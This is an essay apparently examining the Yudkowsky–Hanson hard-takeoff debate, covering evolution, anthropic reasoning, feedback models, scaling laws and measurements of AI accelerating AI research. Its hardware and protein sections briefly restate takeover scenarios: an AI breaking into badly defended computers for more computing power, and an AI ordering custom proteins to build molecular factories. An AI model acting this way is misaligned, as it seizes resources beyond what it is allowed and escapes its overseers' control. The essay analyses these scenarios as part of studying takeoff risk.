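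Yudkowsky thinks the evidence shows diminishing returns only on a "baroque" reading. But small gains in intelligence can bring outsized rewards in contests other than mating. Wherever rivals try to outwit one another, being slightly smarter than the others is an advantage, however smart everyone already is. Yudkowsky's own 2008 sketch of hominid evolution included politics, outwitting rivals and the sexual appeal of wit. If that sketch is right, small gains may have brought outsized rewards for much of hominid history, which is close to the reading he calls baroque.

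### Would anyone have seen evolution fail?

Another reader objected in 2008 that the rapid rise of hominids might be a selection effect. Conditions on Earth may have happened to favor intelligence for a while, and planets where they never did would have no observers. Shulman and Bostrom argued that even if intelligence arose on only one in 10^1000 planets with life, every civilization would find that evolution had produced its ancestors.

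A third reader answered that this kind of luck should be spread over all of evolutionary history rather than concentrated in the last stretch. Physicist Brandon Carter's 1983 "hard steps" model makes that answer precise. A hard step is one that would take longer, on average, than the planet stays habitable.

Hanson, who developed the model, imagined people with one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, and we hear only from people who open all five. Shulman and Bostrom report his example of a success, in which the times were about 0.005, 0.09, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. The two shortest times probably belong to the two easiest locks, but we can't tell from the other three which lock would take 100 hours on average.

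This happens because someone working on a hundred-hour lock has a tiny chance of opening it in any given minute, and that chance is about the same in the first minute as in the last. The same is true of a million-hour lock, but the chance is ten thousand times smaller. A lock's difficulty therefore affects how many people open it within the hour, but hardly affects when they do. Hard steps tend to be evenly spaced for the same reason. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (Watson 2025) gives the expected time of step *m* out of *n* as *mt*/(*n* + 1), where *t* is how long the planet stays habitable. Four hard steps in 5.7 billion years should come a little over a billion years apart.

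Yudkowsky concludes that the time from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens* is too short to be a plausible hard step. With the figures just given, the chance that two given neighboring steps fall within six million years of each other is about 0.4%. But this is evidence against two hard steps in the hominid line, and his conclusion requires ruling out even one. Shulman and Bostrom infer only that there has been at most one hard step since the split from chimpanzees.

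A single hard step could be that recent because observers appear soon after the last step, whenever it comes. The question is how long the step had been possible before it happened. If it required something like an *Australopithecus* brain, it had not been possible for long, and Yudkowsky is probably right. But if many kinds of animal could have taken it at any time over hundreds of millions of years, it was a long time coming, and our lineage took it by chance.

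Watson takes the second view, counting the traits that separate humans from their close relatives as an unlikely step because he sees no fundamental reason why a technological species could not have arisen at any time in the last 500 million years. Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues note in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) that Carter's own examples of hard steps included "the final breakthrough in cerebral development". They conjecture that life faces two great obstacles, the genetic code and symbolic language. A code and its interpreter have to arise together because each is useless without the other.

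Other animals provide some evidence free of this selection effect. Octopuses, crows and elephants evolved considerable intelligence separately from us, and our existence did not depend on their doing so. This suggests that evolution can produce that much intelligence without extraordinary luck, at least once animals have nervous systems. But no other surviving lineage has reached the human level, so there is no similar evidence about the remaining step to human intelligence.

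In *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) reject hard steps altogether. They propose that complex life had to wait for the Earth's surface to become suitable, and that humans arose fairly quickly once it was, "on time" rather than early or late. If they are right, human evolution did not take great luck that a selection effect could hide, and Yudkowsky's view of the last few million years is safer than it is under the model he used to defend it. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026), by contrast, treats our arrival near the end of the Earth's habitable period as evidence that life is slow to develop intelligence, though only weak evidence.

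Philosophers also disagree about how to reason from one's own existence. The lockpicking argument treats us as a random sample of observers. Some philosophers add that the fact that we exist at all favors theories with many observers, and therefore theories on which intelligence evolves easily. Shulman and Bostrom find that this reasoning would outweigh almost any contrary evidence, and some people will distrust it for that reason.

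The anthropic objection leaves much of the returns argument intact, because one lucky step could not hide a long series of increasingly hard ones. But if language was the lucky step, and most of the gain in ability came through language, then the steady growth of the brain is poor evidence of how hard that gain was.

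## From evolution to an AI that improves itself

Even if hominid evolution showed that better minds are not much harder to produce, a hard takeoff would not follow. Smarter hominids did not improve natural selection's methods, so Yudkowsky also has to claim that an AI's own ability will set the pace of its improvement. He has to claim as well that engineers will not get stuck at stages that evolution passed easily.

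### Feedback

Yudkowsky explained feedback in 2008 with a bond that pays $10 a year. An owner who spends the interest has received $10 after one year, $20 after two and $30 after three. The total is *y* = *mt*, where *m* is the yearly payment and *t* the number of years. If the owner instead buys more bonds with the interest, the total grows in proportion to its size. Then d*y*/d*t* = *my*, where *m* is now the interest rate, and the solution is exponential growth, as with compound interest. Yudkowsky compared natural selection working on brains to the owner who spends the interest, and an AI that rewrites itself to the owner who reinvests it.

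In 2013 Yudkowsky used a nuclear pile instead. In a pile, *k* is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. In the first man-made chain reaction, in Chicago in December 1942, *k* was 1.0006 and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly because a few of the neutrons emerged late. If the prompt neutrons, which emerge almost immediately, had given the same *k* on their own, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

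For an AI, *k* is how much further improvement each improvement sets off. As the pile illustrates, the speed depends on both *k* and how long each round takes. An AI that edits its own software can finish a round much faster than one that has to wait for a new chip factory. The essay *Why AI may not foom* objects that we can't learn from the physics of uranium how long a round would take for an AI.

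### Must it stall or explode?

Yudkowsky claimed in 2008 that a system which improves itself should either stall or explode, since steady growth would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns. One of his examples of stalling was a compiler that optimizes its own code, which gets faster once and then can't improve further. Another was EURISKO, a program that could modify its own rules of thumb, which made a few useful changes and then stopped improving.

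Phil Goetz, a reader, called this the most important and controversial claim in the argument and asked for better support, including "equations worked out with specific numbers". He found it convincing only if nothing in the process counteracted growth. Yudkowsky asked what would do so other than diminishing returns, which he thought history had already nearly ruled out. But that history was largely the record of hominid evolution, so his reply is no stronger than the returns argument.

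A simple family of equations, which neither of them used, illustrates the problem. Let d*y*/d*t* = *y*^*p*, where *y* is ability and starts at 1. The exponent *p* sets how strongly present ability speeds up further improvement.

| *p* | *y* at *t* = 10 |
|---|---|
| −1 | 4.6 |
| 0 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 36 |
| 1 | about 22,000 |
| 1.1 | infinite at *t* = 10 |
| 2 | already infinite at *t* = 1 |

Every value of *p* above 0 and up to 1 gives growth that keeps speeding up but never becomes infinite. Only an exactly exponential curve needs an exact value. Nor does an explosion have to be quick. If *y* starts out growing at a rate of 100% a year, *p* = 1.1 takes ten years to blow up. (Real systems would hit physical limits first.)

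Exponential growth can also be slow. One reader pointed out that *m* in Yudkowsky's equation can take any value, and that no particular value separates slow from fast. *Why AI may not foom* imagines an AI that, after 80 years of research, is as capable as all the world's AI researchers combined. It then adds one year's worth of progress to the 80 years' worth already made, or about 1.3% a year. The doubling time is around 58 years by the essay's estimate, though compound growth makes it closer to 55. The example assumes that the AI gets no extra hardware, which Yudkowsky would not accept.

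Yudkowsky put the claim better in the comments. He argued that people would experience only a narrow band of all possible speeds as gradual, so an AI would probably be too slow to notice or too fast to follow. But people build an AI on human schedules and with human supply chains, so rather than starting at a random speed, it starts inside the band and has to leave it.

He also argued that feedback would be strong. Human brains have hardly changed for thousands of years, yet technology has grown exponentially or faster, so brains that were improving should produce even faster growth. Some people expected an AI to use up the easy improvements. He replied that they never explained why these should run out at about the human level and not far above it.

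The weakness in this argument is that the number of people working on technology also grew. Goetz noted that chip makers had kept up their progress only by investing exponentially more. Economists now frame the question using *r*, the number of times software doubles in quality when the total research effort behind it doubles. If AI does all the research, and better software means proportionally more research, progress speeds up only when *r* is above 1, which corresponds to *p* above 1 in the table. So to tell whether an AI would improve explosively, researchers would have to measure *r*, because the chimpanzee comparison doesn't provide a value for it.

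### Evolution's difficulties and engineers' difficulties

Even if improvement did not get harder for evolution, it might get harder for people. Yudkowsky accepts that the same things will not be equally hard for both. He argues only that no stage should be harder for an engineer than it was for natural selection. For example, evolution has almost never produced a freely rotating wheel, because half a wheel is useless, but an engineer can picture the whole wheel and adjust the design. Evolution does, however, have a head start of hundreds of millions of years.

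Yudkowsky imagines a world in which engineers take 80 years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus* and another 90 to reach *Homo sapiens*. This would astonish him, because evolution took far longer to get to *erectus* from scratch than to get from there to us. He considers the objection that engineers might find both stages easier than evolution did, but the first so much easier that the two take them about equally long. He replies that this is possible, but that nothing we have observed suggests it and such specific irregularities are improbable.

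He also repeats his comparison of human intelligence to the icing on a cake, with chimpanzee intelligence as the cake. He argues that anyone who could build chimpanzee-level intelligence should be able to reach the human level.

In a footnote he imagines a visitor from the future telling him that the second stage had taken as long as the first. He would conclude that engineers had found a way to match *erectus* on most tasks without building anything like an *erectus*, and that their method did not extend to what *sapiens* can do. He mentions chess programs, which beat people by methods quite unlike ours.

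This footnote fits what happened better than the cake analogy does. Language models write essays and computer code, but nobody has built a machine that could look after itself in a forest as a chimpanzee does. Engineers were able to produce many distinctively human abilities first because they trained the models on text that people had already written, a resource evolution never had. The order in which abilities evolved is therefore a poor guide to the order in which engineers achieve them, and AI may have no stage that corresponds to *Homo erectus*.

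### More hardware

Yudkowsky wrote that hominid brains grew about fivefold in five million years, while a successful AI might spread onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. He imagined an AI on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to make its planned improvements. It might break into badly defended computers and get ten thousand times as much computing power. Even if it then improved itself only ten times as fast, the work would take five years. Each later improvement would also run on all the new machines, which might be enough to push *k* above 1.

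This was more plausible for an AI in a university basement than for today's leading models, which companies already train in some of the world's largest data centers. No data center five thousand times larger exists for them to move to. Spending more on running an AI also brings diminishing returns. METR (2026), an organization that tests AI systems, observes that agents (AIs that carry out tasks by themselves) do better than people on small budgets but worse on large ones, because returns fall off faster for agents. METR expects this to change eventually.

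Training has steeply diminishing returns of its own. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. In the scaling laws that Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, loss fell roughly as the 0.05 power of the amount of computing, so ten times as much computing cut it by about 11%. Steady gains in AI have needed exponentially more hardware, at least when the software stays the same, whereas Yudkowsky had inferred from the modest growth of hominid brains that steady gains in intelligence would not. His inference was conditional on software improving as well, and it has. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects estimates that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves about every six to eight months. A small fall in loss can also bring a large gain in what a model can do.

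### How AI has progressed

METR also measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes people. Most of the tasks are in software. Claude Opus 3 managed about four minutes in March 2024, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Claude Opus 4.5 managed 4 hours and 50 minutes, a figure that METR's David Rein explains in *47* (2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, near the limit of what its tasks could measure. From four minutes to 16 hours is about eight doublings. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), adds that the abilities used in AI research are also getting harder to measure.

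These results favor Yudkowsky on the step from evolution to engineering, because engineers did not stall in moving from models that could do tasks of a few minutes to models that could do tasks of a working day or more. The results are weaker evidence about feedback, since people designed these models and the companies spent much more on computing each year. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress on three of its four measures of ability sped up around the time developers began training models to reason at length before answering, while the fourth showed no acceleration. A new training method invented by people explains this pattern at least as well as AI improving itself.

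AI's abilities are also uneven in a way that no animal's are. METR reported in March 2026 that the maintainers of software projects would reject about half of the AI-written changes that passed an automated test. This unevenness counts against treating AI development as a climb from mouse to chimpanzee to human, but not against feedback from self-improvement. Yudkowsky remarked in another footnote that an AI at about the level of *Homo erectus* might still be unusually good at programming and improve itself from there.

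Proteins are a more awkward case for Yudkowsky. In his 2013 scenario, an AI improves itself by every quick method available until it can work out how proteins fold. It then orders custom proteins from laboratories and uses them to build molecular factories. When he announced the report, some readers thought protein folding was too hard for any AI. They argued over whether it belonged to a class of problems with no known fast solution, and one replied that nature folds proteins anyway. DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved structure prediction for single proteins in 2020, so Yudkowsky was right that AI could do it. But AlphaFold was a specialized system that people had trained on known structures, and it neither improved itself nor went on to build anything, so he was wrong to place this step so late in a takeoff.

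No developer has left the others far behind. According to SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries, the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o came out. This favors Hanson on whether a single AI would pull ahead, though OpenAI had by then moved on to a new kind of model. It can't show what would happen if one company's AI began to improve itself much faster than the rest.

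### AI that works on AI

The feedback loop that Yudkowsky described is now partly closed, with people still involved. In September 2026 Anthropic said that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, 2026). *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, adds that the share had been below 1% in February and that Claude did none of the measured work entirely on its own. Claude also did the rating, so the exact percentage should be treated with some caution.

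AI can contribute to its own improvement without speeding it up much. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's record of pretraining loss. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss on OpenAI's own code had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. AI improving itself could explain the acceleration, but gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then benefited all at once from two years of human research and unused computing power. If so, progress should slow once that backlog is used up. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, also points out that pretraining loss leaves out the later stage of training, in which models learn to solve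 problems and write code.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is more direct. It found that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and that AI was probably the main reason the faster pace had continued. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the second finding.

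Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster research labor must become to double the rate of AI progress. More computing power accounts for part of that progress, so software must improve two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If that matters as much as their labor, the labor must speed up by the square of two to three, or four to nine times. Easy ideas then run out sooner, which raises the figure to perhaps ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times. So AI does accelerate its own development, but a tenfold gain in labor has only doubled the rate of progress, which is the sort of resistance Goetz asked about. Cotra nevertheless warns that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

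Whether self-improvement compounds depends on *r*, and estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reviews work by Ege Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI and concludes that the returns may be high enough for explosive growth, but that the evidence is not conclusive. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, of the research group Forethought, put *r* between 0.4 and 3.6, with a middle estimate of 1.2. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) explains that such estimates could be too high because they come from years when computing power was growing quickly, which may have made research look more productive than it was. They could also be too low because they mostly ignore improvements made after pretraining.

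Limited computing power could also weaken the loop. If research needs experiments as well as ideas, an AI that thinks more will soon have more ideas than it has computing power to test. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows that self-improvement can die out for this reason. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a condition much like *k* > 1. By its rough estimate, Anthropic would meet this condition if moving from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made research 15% more productive, but the actual gain was probably smaller.

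That estimate came before METR's assessment, which moved Davidson somewhat towards expecting an explosion. In Davidson (2026), *Updates from METR report*, he argues that the doubling of Anthropic's pace rules out the strongest claims about computing bottlenecks, because labor grew faster and computing power did not. Bottlenecks could still appear later, and he thinks it "could go either way". Even without an explosion, he expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times faster. A one-time speedup of that size would be a great change but not a hard takeoff.

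### Yudkowsky and Hanson since

Yudkowsky and Hanson have both returned to the debate. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go in days without studying human games and became stronger than its predecessors. Yudkowsky took this as evidence for his side, because a fairly simple method had succeeded without centuries of human knowledge of the game. Hanson did not think that success at one board game was much evidence about general intelligence. By 2021 Yudkowsky thought events had gone further in his direction than he had predicted. In 2023 Hanson still thought a hard takeoff unlikely, because one system would have to find an exceptionally fast way of improving itself and get ahead of everyone else before its owners noticed.

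Yudkowsky has the stronger case on simple methods. Pachocki describes modern AI as mostly harnessing what comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. Hanson's doubt that a single project would outpace the rest of the world has held up better, at least while people still do much of the work.
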